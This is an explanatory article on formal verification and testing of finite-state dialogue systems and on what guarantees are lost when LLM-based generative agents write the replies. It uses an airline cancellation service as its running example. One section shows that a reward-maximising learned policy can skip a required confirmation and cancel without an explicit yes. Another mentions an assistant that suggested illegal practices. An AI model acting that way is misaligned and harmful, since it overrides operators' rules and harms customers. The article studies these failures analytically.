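# What verification guarantees are lost when finite-state dialogue systems become generative

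## What is a finite-state dialogue system, and what is a generative one?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text, usually to get a task done such as changing a flight or checking a bank balance. For a long time, companies built their dialogue systems for customers as finite-state systems. Designers specified a fixed list of the states a conversation could be in, the moves between those states, and the exact words of every reply. Companies now increasingly use generative agents instead, in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, writes the replies. The LLM may also choose which actions to carry out in the company's databases.

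Generative agents can handle far more of what people say. But an engineer could go through the old list and establish, before the first customer called, that the system would never do certain things. How much of that assurance remains with a generative agent is a verification question, and answering it requires a fairly precise definition of each kind of system.

### The parts of a dialogue system

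*Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a standard architecture with six components. Two of them, speech recognition and speech synthesis, are needed only when the user speaks aloud. The other four interpret the user's words and produce a response.

Understanding turns the user's words into something the program can act on. It extracts an intent (show flights) and the values of slots, which are named blanks such as origin city and date, from a request like "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday." State tracking records everything the user has settled so far in the conversation. The dialogue policy decides what the system does next. (This differs from the company policy, which is the written business rules.) Generation puts the chosen action into words, and in the simplest systems it fills in a template.

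A dialogue policy can be very simple. Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot had a value, then queried a database and reported the result. Jurafsky and Martin also describe a slightly richer policy based on the speech recogniser's confidence in its transcription. Below a threshold α, the system rejects the utterance ("I'm sorry, I didn't understand that"). Between α and a higher threshold β, it asks for explicit confirmation ("Is that correct?"). Between β and a still higher threshold γ, it includes the confirmation in its next question, and above γ it doesn't confirm at all.

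Understanding what callers say is the hard part, and commercial designers made it easier by narrowing what callers were likely to say. *Where Do We Go from Here?* (Pieraccini and Huerta, 2008) explains that each question came with its own grammar, a small set of expected answers. After "Please say yes or no", the recogniser listened for yes, no, a reasonable number of synonyms, and command words like "help" and "operator". Whatever the caller said, the rest of the program received one of a few input classes: "yes", "no" or "not understood".

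### The finite-state machine

With the input reduced to classes, designers could write the dialogue policy as a finite-state machine. Formally this is a tuple (*Q*, Σ, Ω, δ, λ, *q*₀, *F*):

- *Q* is a finite set of states, *q*₀ is the state in which every conversation starts, and *F* is the subset of final states, in which it ends.
- Σ is a finite set of inputs, here the input classes.
- Ω is a finite set of outputs, here prewritten replies and fixed database operations.
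- δ is the transition function. Given a state and an input, it returns the next state.
- λ is the output function. Given a state, it returns what the system says or does on entering it.

A finite-state dialogue system must have finite sets of inputs and outputs as well as a finite set of states, *Q*. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) defines the dialogue manager of a medical triage assistant in almost the same terms, with a finite set of states and a transition function. But the manager's input alphabet is the set of all possible strings, and its output alphabet is the set of all possible messages, some of which an LLM writes. One can't list its behaviour input by input, even though its states can be drawn on a page.

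A small example can be listed completely. Suppose an airline runs a service that only cancels reservations. The user has three attempts to give a valid reservation ID. The system then checks whether the fare rules allow a cancellation. If they do, it asks for confirmation, and the user has three attempts to answer yes or no. Each conversation ends in one of three outcomes: Cancelled, Unchanged, or Handoff to a person.

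| State | What the system says or does | Input class → next state |
|---|---|---|
| ID1 (start) | Asks for the reservation ID | valid → Check; invalid → ID2 |
| ID2 | Asks again | valid → Check; invalid → ID3 |
| ID3 | Asks a last time | valid → Check; invalid → Handoff |
| Check | Looks up the fare rules; says nothing | eligible → Confirm1; ineligible → Unchanged |
| Confirm1 | "Cancel this reservation? Please say yes or no." | yes → Cancelled; no → Unchanged; not understood → Confirm2 |
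| Confirm2 | Repeats the question | yes → Cancelled; no → Unchanged; not understood → Confirm3 |
| Confirm3 | Repeats the question a last time | yes → Cancelled; no → Unchanged; not understood → Handoff |
| Cancelled (final) | Cancels the reservation and confirms it | none |
| Unchanged (final) | Tells the user that the reservation stands | none |
| Handoff (final) | Transfers the user to a person | none |

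The system has 10 states. The three ID states have two transitions each, Check has two, and the three confirmation states have three each, for a total of 17. Seven non-final states and seven input classes give 49 combinations, but only those 17 can occur because, for example, the grammar active in ID1 never returns a "yes".

There are 25 possible complete conversations. A user who gets past the ID stage does so on the first, second or third attempt. After that, there is one way to be ineligible and seven ways through the confirmation, which are a yes or a no on any of three attempts (six ways) and three unclear answers in a row (one way). So 3 × (1 + 7) = 24 conversations reach the check, and in the remaining one all three IDs are invalid. Nine of the 25 end in Cancelled, twelve in Unchanged and four in Handoff.

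The figure of 25 holds only at the level of input classes. "Yes", "yeah, go on" and "please do" count as the same input, and if the recogniser mistakes a "no" for a "yes", the machine will move to Cancelled as designed. A well-defined transition can therefore fire at the wrong time, and the error rate can be high. In the triage assistant of Shaposhnikov and colleagues, the classifier that decides whether a chat is an emergency caught 49% of the real emergencies in a test set, at a threshold that the clinical stakeholders had chosen to limit false alarms.

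### Call flows and functional models

The telephone industry calls the table above a call flow, which is a graph with a prompt on each node and the user's choices on the arrows. The current node is the whole state, so someone who knows that the conversation has reached Confirm2 knows everything that can affect what happens next.

Call flows grow quickly once users volunteer information. Pieraccini and Huerta give the example of a flight enquiry in which the system asks for the date and the caller may answer with any subset of date, origin, destination and airline. A pure call flow needs 15 arrows at that one node, one for each non-empty subset. Designers therefore moved to what Pieraccini and Huerta call the functional model, in which each node can run arbitrary code that reads and writes stored variables, and the arrows can carry arbitrary conditions on those variables.

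The airline service is shorter in this form, with 6 nodes and 9 arrows. One node asks for the ID, one checks eligibility, one asks for confirmation, and the other three are the outcomes. A counter records the attempts, so the state is now the node together with the counter's value. If the code resets the counter to 1 whenever the conversation moves on, the reachable combinations are the same ten as before. If the programmer forgets the reset, a user who needed three attempts at the ID reaches the confirmation question with the counter at 3, and a single unclear answer sends that user to Handoff. The diagram of nodes and arrows does not show this bug.

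Here the counter has only three values, so an engineer can expand the functional version back into a table. That no longer works in general when a variable holds free text or an unbounded number, and Pieraccini and Huerta write that the functional model is "not, computationally, a finite state model". The term is commonly used more loosely, as in material on VoiceXML, a markup language for telephone applications. *Dialogue*, a slide from the web standards body W3C, describes a VoiceXML program as "basically, a finite state automaton" and mentions its variables in the next line. Much of what the industry sold as finite-state was functional, though designers still aimed to specify the behaviour for every situation in advance, a principle Pieraccini and Huerta call VUI-completeness (VUI stands for voice user interface).

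### The same service as a generative agent

To build the cancellation service as a generative agent, the airline writes no table. It writes a system prompt, a text that the software places in front of every conversation, and puts the company policy there in ordinary English:

> You help customers cancel reservations. Ask for the reservation ID. After three invalid IDs, transfer the customer to a person. Look up the reservation and check that the fare rules allow a cancellation. Before you cancel, name the reservation and get an explicit yes. After three unclear answers, transfer the customer to a person.

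The airline also gives the model descriptions of tools, which are functions the model can have the surrounding software run. For example, *τ²-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that researchers use to test such agents, includes an airline with fourteen tools. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists them by name, including get_reservation_details, cancel_reservation and transfer_to_human_agents.

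The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far make up the context. From the context the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context, and has the model compute a new distribution for the token after it. The probability of a whole reply *w*₁ … *w*ₙ is then the product of the steps:

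*p*(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | context) = *p*(*w*₁ | context) × *p*(*w*₂ | context, *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ₙ | context, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

Because each step is a draw, the same context can lead to one reply today and a differently worded one tomorrow.

The model generates tool calls by the same process. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) formally describes the model as producing one of three outputs at each turn: a reply in natural language, a tool call, or a marker that routes the user to another agent. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model then continues generating. For example, if the model generates the tokens for cancel_reservation with a reservation's ID, the software removes that reservation from the database.

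One mechanism now does all four jobs. No separate component maps the user's words to an input class, and no variable records that the conversation is at Confirm2. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines the state of such a conversation as the contents of the databases together with the entire history of messages and actions, where a message can be any natural-language text.

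An airline that has a flow chart can turn it into a prompt more or less mechanically. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this for three business procedures in *Beyond IVR*. In one of their two designs, they wrote the whole procedure into a single system prompt, with the branches as if-then statements and the tools for every step available throughout. Such an agent could call cancel_reservation in its first turn, whereas the system in the table can reach Cancelled only through three arrows, each of which includes a "yes". The tool may not block an invalid cancellation. According to the *τ²-bench* airline policy, "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met", so the agent must check them.

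Rules written in English can also be ambiguous, as the same policy shows. It requires an explicit yes before any action that updates the booking database, and lists those actions in brackets: booking, modifying flights, editing baggage, changing cabin class and updating passenger information. The list omits cancelling, although the corresponding list in the retail policy of Barres and colleagues includes it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces an airline policy that its agent receives as a system prompt, with the same omission. The text doesn't settle whether a cancellation needs a yes, though most people would probably assume it does. A transition table would settle it, because the table either contains a transition into Cancelled that doesn't require a "yes" or it doesn't.

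### Guarantees, safety and liveness

An engineer needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, to judge whether either version of the service is correct. The specification applies to traces, which are ordered records of individual conversations, including any tool calls.

Testing means running some conversations and comparing their traces with the specification. The results apply directly only to those conversations. Verification means showing that, under stated assumptions, every trace the system can produce meets the specification. A statement established this way is a guarantee. If only 25 conversations are possible, an engineer who tests all of them has verified the table at the level of input classes. Chaitanya and Gundakaram, who work for a vendor of customer-service agents, report 99% reliability for 35 such agents, meaning that no test failed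 in 99% of daily test runs over three weeks. That figure is useful to an operator, but it does not guarantee what the agents will do in conversations outside the test set.

The specification for the airline has two rules. The first is that the system never cancels a reservation without an explicit yes. This is a safety property, a rule that something bad never happens. A finite trace is enough to show a violation, because once the record contains a cancellation with no yes before it, nothing later in the conversation can make the trace satisfy the rule.

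The other rule is that every conversation reaches an outcome within six user turns. Without the six-turn limit, it would be a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens. No finite trace can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen at the next turn. But a trace with six user turns and no outcome violates the bounded rule, so the bounded rule is a safety property too. It is also more useful to an airline, because an outcome that is only guaranteed eventually could take a very long time. Conversations in the table take at most six user turns, three for the ID and three for the confirmation, since the automatic check uses none. Three of the 25 conversations take all six.

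Both rules rest on assumptions. The limit of six assumes that the system counts silence as an invalid or unclear answer after some seconds, and that the caller doesn't hang up. The rule about an explicit yes needs a definition of what counts as one. In the finite-state version, the grammar at the confirmation question defines this in advance. A generative agent's trace may contain "sure, I guess, if there's no fee", followed by a call to cancel_reservation, and whoever checks the trace must first decide whether that was a yes.

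## What could be proved about a finite-state dialogue?

VUI-completeness, the principle that designers specify a system's behaviour for every situation in advance, also limits how a conversation may end. Pieraccini and Huerta accept only two outcomes. Either the user completes the task as specified, or the system activates a fallback, such as a transfer to an operator. In the airline's cancellation service, the fallback is Handoff. The input classes "invalid" and "not understood" cover whatever the grammar doesn't recognise, so a caller who says something unrelated at ID1 moves to ID2.

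The specification was a document containing a graph of the dialogue states and tables that gave the exact wording of each prompt and the kinds of utterance the system would accept at each turn. The client signed it off, and developers then implemented it. The delivered system was therefore right or wrong in a fairly plain sense, depending on whether it matched the document. Research systems rarely had such a document. In the Communicator programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, several teams built travel-planning systems to common requirements. Pieraccini and Huerta write that if the teams had agreed on a VUI-complete specification, part of the evaluation would have been to check each system against it.

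A complete specification defines what happens in every situation, but it can still define the wrong thing. If the designer of the cancellation service draws the "no" arrow from Confirm1 to Cancelled, the table still has an entry for every situation, but the service cancels when the customer says "no". Developers kept the graph as data, separate from the program that executed it, so the program could easily check it for some mistakes, such as unreachable nodes and loops. But to find a wrong arrow, someone has to compare the service's behaviour with what the airline wants.

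### Covering the table with tests

Test engineers measure how much of a state machine their tests exercise. The cancellation service has 10 states and 17 transitions, and the table below gives the fewest conversations needed to meet each common coverage measure.

| Measure | What the tests must include | Fewest conversations |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Every state | 3 |
| Transition coverage | Every transition | 9 |
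| Path coverage | Every complete conversation | 25 |

Three conversations are enough for state coverage. One caller gives two invalid IDs and then a valid one, answers the confirmation question unclearly twice, and then says yes. That conversation visits eight states. A caller with an ineligible fare reaches Unchanged, and a caller with three invalid IDs reaches Handoff. But none of these callers says "no" to the confirmation question, so all three tests pass even if "no" leads to Cancelled.

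Transition coverage would expose that arrow. It takes at least nine conversations, because nine of the 17 transitions lead into a final state and each conversation can use only one of those nine. Nine conversations are enough if some callers need a second or third attempt at the ID.

The other 16 conversations add nothing as long as the system really executes the table. The next state depends only on the current state and the input, so if all 17 transitions are right, every sequence of them is right too. Path coverage matters when the system has memory that the diagram doesn't show, as in the functional version of the service with its 6 nodes, 9 arrows and a counter. Five conversations cover all nine arrows there:

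- a caller gives three invalid IDs;
- a caller has an ineligible fare;
- three callers give a valid ID straight away, and then one says yes, one says no and one answers unclearly three times.

Suppose the programmer forgot to reset the counter between the ID and the confirmation. All five tests still pass, because no caller in them reaches the confirmation question after a failed attempt at the ID. If the engineer runs all 25 conversations, in eight of them the system transfers the caller to a person too early.

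So there is a good case for running every conversation where that is possible. *Formal Verification of Multimodal Dialogs in Pervasive Environments* (Radomski, 2015) states that testing can be exhaustive if the program distinguishes a finite number of input types and returns to a known state after a fixed number of inputs. The cancellation service meets this condition. A service that asks 20 questions in a row, with three input types at each, also meets it, but has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, conversations. If callers can say "repeat" as often as they like, the number of conversations is infinite.

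### Searching states instead of conversations

Model checking avoids this by exploring states. Three routes lead to Confirm1 in the cancellation service, because a caller may need one, two or three attempts at the ID. What can happen after Confirm1 is the same for all three, so a program has to work it out only once.

An engineer might want to prove that the system never cancels a reservation without an explicit yes. The table doesn't record whether the caller has said yes, so the engineer adds one bit of memory that switches on when the input "yes" arrives at a confirmation question. Each combined state pairs a state from the table with the value of the bit. The rule holds exactly when the system can never reach Cancelled with the bit off.

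The model checker starts from ID1 with the bit off. It follows each transition out of that state, adds any combined state not already found to a list, then takes the next state from the list and repeats the process until the list is empty. The search finds ten of the 20 conceivable combined states: Cancelled with the bit on, and the other nine states with the bit off. It follows every transition from every state the system can reach, so the absence of Cancelled with the bit off proves that the system can't reach that state.

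Suppose the designer mistakenly sent "not understood" at Confirm3 to Cancelled. The search then reaches Cancelled with the bit off. Because the program records how it reached each state, it can work backwards and print a counterexample trace: a valid ID, an eligible fare, three unclear answers, and a cancelled reservation. The designer can replay that conversation to see which arrow is wrong.

To check the rule that every conversation reaches an outcome within six user turns, the engineer replaces the bit with a count of turns. The search finds 30 combined states, and no unfinished conversation has gone past five turns, so the rule holds. For a service this small, an engineer might as well test every conversation, since there are only 25 of them, fewer than the combined states.

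Once callers can say "repeat" at any of the six questions, the number of possible conversations is infinite, but the table still has only ten states, and the model checker proves the explicit-yes rule by following 23 transitions. The six-turn rule now fails, and the counterexample is a caller who asks to hear the first question again six times.

A proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. In the case of the programmer who forgot to reset the counter, a model checker would correctly report that both of the airline's rules hold, because callers who are transferred too early have not lost a reservation and have reached an outcome within six turns. To find the bug with a model checker, the engineer would have to add the property that everyone who reaches the confirmation question gets three attempts to answer it. Exhaustive testing against the table catches the error without anyone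 having thought of it, because the table specifies the whole behaviour.

Radomski gives the general form of the method. A dialogue *M* satisfies a property *p* when no sequence of events is both possible in *M* and a violation of *p*:

*M* ⊨ *p* if and only if *L*(*B*(*M*)) ∩ *L*(*B*(¬*p*)) = ∅

Here *B*(*M*) and *B*(¬*p*) are Büchi automata built from the dialogue and from the negation of the property, and *L* is the set of sequences that an automaton accepts. Büchi automata read infinitely long sequences and accept those that pass through an accepting state infinitely often. A finished conversation is treated as staying in its final state forever. Liveness properties, such as "every caller eventually reaches an outcome", require infinite sequences because a counterexample is a path into a loop that the dialogue can follow forever. If callers can say "repeat", there is such a loop at ID1.

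### Spoken prompts for people with cognitive impairment

*Rigorous Development of Prompting Dialogues* (Turner, Gillespie and McMichael, 2011) applied these methods to dialogues in which a mistake could injure someone. The dialogues guide people with dementia, brain injuries or other cognitive impairments through everyday tasks such as putting on an artificial leg, where an error might cause a fall. The system asks yes-or-no questions such as "Have you got both brakes on?" A yes usually leads to the next check, and a no leads to questions and prompts that help solve the problem. A confusing prompt is especially hard on a user already struggling with the task.

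The four dialogues covered testing blood sugar, washing hands, putting on an artificial leg, and making a strawberry smoothie. The hand-washing dialogue came from a research system called COACH, and the others from one called GUIDE. McMichael redrew them as diagrams in CRESS, a graphical notation for describing services. Software then translated each diagram into LOTOS, an internationally standardised language for formal specifications. Each question became a LOTOS process, which is something like a subroutine. Its parameters included the history of the user's answers and the number of times the system had given the prompt. The dialogues used text instead of speech.

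Turner wrote the tests and the properties separately, from an understanding of what the dialogues were meant to do. This division of labour matters because if the person who draws a diagram also writes its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, and the tests will pass despite the mistake.

The 62 test scenarios, 27 of them for the leg, had between 12 and 202 exchanges each. In one, the user hasn't removed the footplates from the chair, accepts help, can't find the clip that releases them, tries again and finds it. Each test ran on the LOTOS specification in a few seconds. The tests worked even where the state space was infinite, because each followed only one scenario. They were also easy to repeat. Turner and colleagues suggest that a therapist who adjusts a dialogue in someone's home could rerun them, whereas a full manual test would hardly be feasible.

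To prove properties of a dialogue, the software translated them into μ-calculus, a logic for describing behaviour, and passed them to a model-checking toolset called CADP. Some properties were generic, such as that the dialogue always exits normally, never gets stuck in an unproductive internal loop, and opens with the expected message. Others were specific to a task. The most important for the leg dialogue was "Finish or Help", which requires that in every run the user eventually hears either "Well done! You have now put your leg on safely" or "Ask a person if you need some help". The property held. Generating the states of the leg dialogue took about ten minutes, and checking each property took between 7 and 13 seconds.

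"Finish or Help" is a liveness property with no limit on the number of turns. The dialogues contain loops, and a user could keep answering "no" at the same point forever, so proving such a property usually requires assuming that the user eventually leaves the loop. Turner and colleagues point out that people give up after hearing the same question several times, and that all four dialogues let the user stop and ask someone for help.

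### What made the proofs possible

None of this worked at first because there were far too many states, so Turner and colleagues simplified the specifications in three steps. The table below gives the number of states after each step, with a dash where they don't give a count.

| Dialogue | Nodes in the diagram | Answers limited to yes and no | Only the latest answer stored | Prompt counter removed |
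|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand washing | 32 | Over the tool's limit | 97,653 | – |
| Artificial leg | 112 | – | 561,770 | 753 |
| Smoothie | 196 | – | Over the tool's limit | 6,853 |

The tool could handle at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) states or transitions. The hand-washing dialogue, the smallest, exceeded this limit even after the researchers restricted the user's words to "yes" and "no". The restricted model still included errors, with separate events for silence and unrecognisable speech.

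At this stage, the history of answers was the main reason the model had too many states. Thirty stored yes/no answers have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations, and the model checker must treat each one as a separate state even if the dialogue never uses the answers again. The designers had avoided prompts that depended on old answers, because people with a poor short-term memory might not remember what they said ten questions ago. These dialogues therefore never reused old answers, and storing only the latest one changed nothing that a user could notice.

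The prompt counter was a similar case. It goes up each time the system repeats a question, and in a dialogue with loops it has no upper limit. VoiceXML designers often use it to give a more detailed prompt after a couple of failures, or to end the call after too many. None of the four dialogues used it, and removing it shrank the leg dialogue from 561,770 states to 753.

Turner and colleagues stress that, unusually for verification, these restrictions did not change how the dialogues behaved. They are right, but this is because the dialogues were so simple. The airline could not drop its counter, since the rule about three attempts depends on it, but the counter needs only three values, so it was easy to keep. If the airline wanted its system to say "You told me earlier that you were travelling with a child", it would also have to store some of the history, and each stored answer could double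 the number of states.

Did the exercise find anything? The leg dialogue had already gone through 17 stages of refinement and a clinical evaluation, and the researchers didn't expect to find much wrong. They found three kinds of error:

- The wording was inconsistent. "Can you put the liner on?" appeared in one place and "Can you put on the liner?" in another. Some questions used a pronoun ("Is it too tight?") that a user with a cognitive impairment could easily fail to connect with the liner.
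- In the smoothie dialogue, some branches led to the wrong place. These errors came from the original GUIDE description, which its developers had checked less thoroughly because nobody gets hurt making a smoothie.
- Some parts of a dialogue did not repeat correctly, because the diagram used a command for clearing earlier answers in the wrong way. The command belongs to CRESS, so these errors probably arose when McMichael redrew the dialogues.

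Turner and colleagues call the errors fairly minor. The original development of GUIDE is perhaps better evidence for the method, because model checkers search for deadlocks, points at which the dialogue cannot continue. The designers often found deadlocks during that development, some of them only in trials with users.

### Process algebra and state charts

Other researchers reached similar results with different formalisms. Shi, Ross and Bateman (2005), in *Formalising Control in Robust Spoken Dialogue Systems*, specified and verified the control of dialogue managers in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a mathematical language for programs that interact by exchanging messages. They were interested in vehicles and robots that share control with a person, where a misunderstanding could be dangerous. The field was evidently small, since Turner and colleagues wrote six years later that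 they knew of no other work that modelled and analysed dialogues mathematically.

Radomski's thesis uses state charts, diagrams in which a state can contain other states and several states can be active at once. Its software translates a state chart into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker. The largest example was the menu interface of the Nvidia Shield, a commercial handheld games console, and involved no speech. The chart has 58 states, but the equivalent ordinary state machine has 65,297, partly because the chart can record the user's last position in a menu and return to it. The resulting program would have been about 440 megabytes long, and SPIN ran out of memory. Radomski then stored the recorded positions in separate variables, which cut the program to about 2.5 megabytes. Building the verifier took about four and a half minutes, and an exhaustive search took another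 nine. The search checked no particular rule, so it shows that verification was feasible at this scale but not that the interface was correct. Proving a rule would have taken at least as long.

### Where the guarantees stopped

All of these proofs cover only what happens after speech recognition. GUIDE achieved 99% recognition accuracy with one person in the room, a small vocabulary, and filters that removed non-human sounds. At that accuracy, if errors are independent, the system has about a 61% chance of correctly recognising all of a user's answers to 50 questions.

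Recognition errors affect some guarantees but not others. The six-turn rule and "Finish or Help" hold for any sequence of input classes, so they hold even when some of the classes are wrong. The rule about an explicit yes can fail, because it refers to what the caller said. Suppose the recogniser mistakes one "no" in a hundred for a "yes". Out of 10,000 callers who decline to cancel, about 100 will lose their reservations, and the system's trace of each of those calls will contain a "yes" before the cancellation. The model checker proved only that the system never cancels unless the recogniser returns "yes", so the recogniser's error rate has to be measured separately.

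Stored variables also limit what can be proved. Turner (2004), in *Analysing Interactive Voice Services*, translated VoiceXML-style services into LOTOS and concluded that full verification was impractical. The state space was usually infinite, because events could carry any string of speech and the dialogue could repeat without end. Radomski met the same problem in state charts. A chart that contains an ordinary scripting language, as in the functional model, can compute anything a computer can, so Radomski had to replace the script with a language restricted to finite data.

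In 2004, Turner searched part of the space using a model of a telephone service for charity donations. An observer process ran alongside the model, counted how often the system asked the same question in a row, and halted the model when the count reached three. A search to a depth of 15 steps found several conversations that reached this limit. In one, the caller presses an invalid key, causes an invalid event and then names a charity that isn't on the list. Each time, the system asks "Which charity?" again, and nothing in the design would ever stop the repetition. A bounded search like this can find faults but can't rule them out, because a loop could still begin after step 15. Researchers have since attached similar observer processes to running chatbots built with Rasa and Dialogflow.

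Turner also tested adding features to a working service, and one result closely resembles the airline's problem. A feature called Confirm asks "Do you wish to proceed?" before the system submits a donation. If the caller says no, it clears the form and starts again. Clearing the form seemed rather drastic, so another feature, Restart, asks "Start over again?" before any form is cleared, and submits the form if the caller doesn't agree. Each feature is reasonable by itself, but together they allow a caller to offer $15 to the Red Cross, say no when asked whether to proceed, decline to start over, and still make the donation. One of the Confirm tests, which had passed before, failed once Restart was added. A designer who didn't rerun the old tests after adding Restart would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

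The language a dialogue is written in could also leave its behaviour undefined. In VoiceXML, a designer can attach conditions to the handlers for events such as silence or unrecognised speech, but according to Turner, VoiceXML does not define what happens if two conditions are true at once. Suppose the airline has one handler that transfers the caller after three unclear answers and another that repeats the question whenever the fare is refundable. On the third unclear answer from a caller with a refundable fare, both apply, and the service may do either. Grammars can overlap in the same way, so that "2500" might be a PIN or an amount of money. A model checker can explore both possibilities, provided that the engineer knows they exist and puts them in the model. But δ then no longer gives a single next state, and the table that the client signed doesn't describe what callers will get.

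The model also differed from the running system. Turner and colleagues proved properties of a LOTOS specification, but users heard a VoiceXML program that a separate translation had produced from the same diagram. The VoiceXML platform had its own faults and sometimes played no audio after an event handler had run, whereas in the model the user always hears the prompt.

Finally, the proofs did not show whether the prompts were good advice. The model checker treats a prompt as a string of characters, so "Finish or Help" would also hold for a dialogue that told people to put their prosthetic leg on backwards, as long as it ended with the right message. The evidence that the instructions worked came from consulting therapists and expert carers, watching people do the tasks, and testing GUIDE with users. In one study, eight amputees with cognitive impairments made significantly fewer safety-critical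 errors and forgot fewer steps when they used the system. Prewritten prompts do offer a finite text that a competent person can read in full and approve. This is especially valuable for health advice, as with Tessa, a chatbot about eating disorders.

### Policies learned from data

From the late 1990s, well before LLMs, some researchers tried to have programs learn dialogue policies instead of writing them by hand. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Paek, 2006) examined whether companies could use such policies in practice.

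The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states *S*, a finite set of actions *A*, a function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function *R*. The program looks for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximises the expected total reward:

*E* [ Σₜ γᵗ *R*ₜ ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, which encourages short dialogues. Typically the designer sets a small negative reward for each turn and a large reward at the end, positive if the conversation succeeded and negative if it failed.

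An optimal policy in this sense can break the airline's rules. Suppose each turn subtracts 1 point, a correct outcome adds 20 and a wrong one subtracts 20. Assume also that asking for confirmation takes one turn and catches every misunderstanding, and ignore the discount and the turns needed to correct a misunderstanding. If the system asks, the expected score is 20 − 1 = 19 points. If it cancels without asking and has misunderstood the caller with probability *p*, the expected score is 20(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 20 − 40*p*. This is higher than 19 whenever *p* is below 2.5%, so in those cases the optimal policy skips the confirmation that the airline requires. A heavier penalty for mistakes lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero.

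Paek's main objection to learned policies was that developers have less control over them. If a customer complains that the system did something puzzling after a particular series of exchanges, a developer with a handwritten policy can find the relevant condition and change it. With a learned policy, the developer may have to alter the rewards, the states, the transition probabilities or the discount factor, and any of these can change what the system does elsewhere. If the developer adds a new variable to the state, the program has to learn the entire policy again. The rewards strongly affect the result, yet designers almost always set them by intuition. Paek compares this with speech recognition, where companies often preferred handwritten grammars to statistical language models, even though they knew the statistical models' advantages, because developers could change a grammar and predict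 exactly what would happen.

Evaluation was also weak, because researchers often tested policies on the same simulated users they had trained them on. They used simulations because learning takes more conversations than real callers can reasonably provide. Paek calls testing this way "essentially cheating", since a policy that has learned from a poor simulation can look good when tested on it and fail on a better one. Paek and Pieraccini later asked, in *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, how far these methods could help developers of commercial systems. Pieraccini and Huerta had already raised a related doubt about research systems that worked out their next action by inference. It may be difficult to predict every situation that could arise with such a system, and then nobody can write a complete specification for a client to sign.

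These are good reasons for a company to be wary, but they mostly concern who writes the policy and who can repair it, not whether it can be verified. If the states and actions are finite, a learned policy is a table, and a model checker can search it for a cancellation without a yes just as it would search a handwritten one. Verification gets harder when the system can't observe the true state and maintains a probability distribution over the possible states, because there are infinitely many distributions. Even then, Paek notes, a program can sometimes learn the policy as a finite-state controller. In either case, a learned policy could choose only from the actions its developers had listed.

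## Which guarantees are lost when a model writes the replies?

A generative agent also has a fixed list of tools, but its developers have no list of the replies it can give, no list of input classes, and no table connecting the two. Seven guarantees of the finite-state cancellation service depended on those lists. The airline loses all seven, wholly or partly, when it turns the service into a generative agent, although some are fairly easy to restore.

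### Replies that people can read in advance

The finite-state service has nine prompts, one for every state except Check, and customers will never hear anything else. The airline's lawyers can read all nine in a few minutes and object to any of them.

An LLM composes a reply token by token. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 50 tokens, about two or three sentences, is

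100,000⁵⁰ = (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

The finite-state service has 25 complete conversations. The generative model has 10²⁵⁰ possible replies, and a computer testing a billion a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only 20 tokens.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that the model would practically never produce. The software can also discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling, for instance, keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. But even with *k* = 2, a single context allows up to 2⁵⁰ replies of 50 tokens, or about a quadrillion.

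A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself rule out verification. The model checker could cover infinitely many conversations once callers could say "repeat", because ten states captured everything that mattered. Nobody has a comparable summary of generated replies. "Your fare is refundable" and "your fare is non-refundable" are almost the same string but mean opposite things, while two replies with no words in common can mean the same thing. *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* (Masserini, 2026) mentions a New York City assistant for businesses that suggested illegal practices. A reviewer would have struck that advice from a list of prewritten replies, but when a model generates it, the user is the first person to read it.

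### A specified response to every input class

The finite-state service is VUI-complete, so its table has an entry even for an irrelevant remark. If a caller at Confirm1 asks whether travel insurance would cover the loss, the service repeats its question. This is unhelpful, but the airline knew in advance it would happen.

The generative version has no input classes. The caller's exact words go into the context, so each phrasing is a different input, and Masserini points out that people can phrase the same request in a potentially unlimited number of ways. The system prompt covers a handful of situations, which don't include a question about insurance. The agent will probably answer sensibly, but it might describe cover that the airline doesn't offer. The designer never decided between these outcomes and may not have thought of the question.

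The airline could also instruct the model to transfer the customer to a person if anything else comes up. That helps, but the model has to judge what counts as "anything else", and the designer can't list those judgements in advance either.

Scoring a test also becomes harder. A finite-state system's reply is correct if it matches the string in the specification. A generative agent can word a correct reply in many ways, so the tester has to interpret each reply and also check what the agent did in the database.

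### Coverage with a known denominator

Nine conversations cover all 17 transitions of the finite-state service, so an engineer who has run them can report 100% transition coverage. A generative agent has no defined set of transitions, so the engineer can't calculate this percentage for it.

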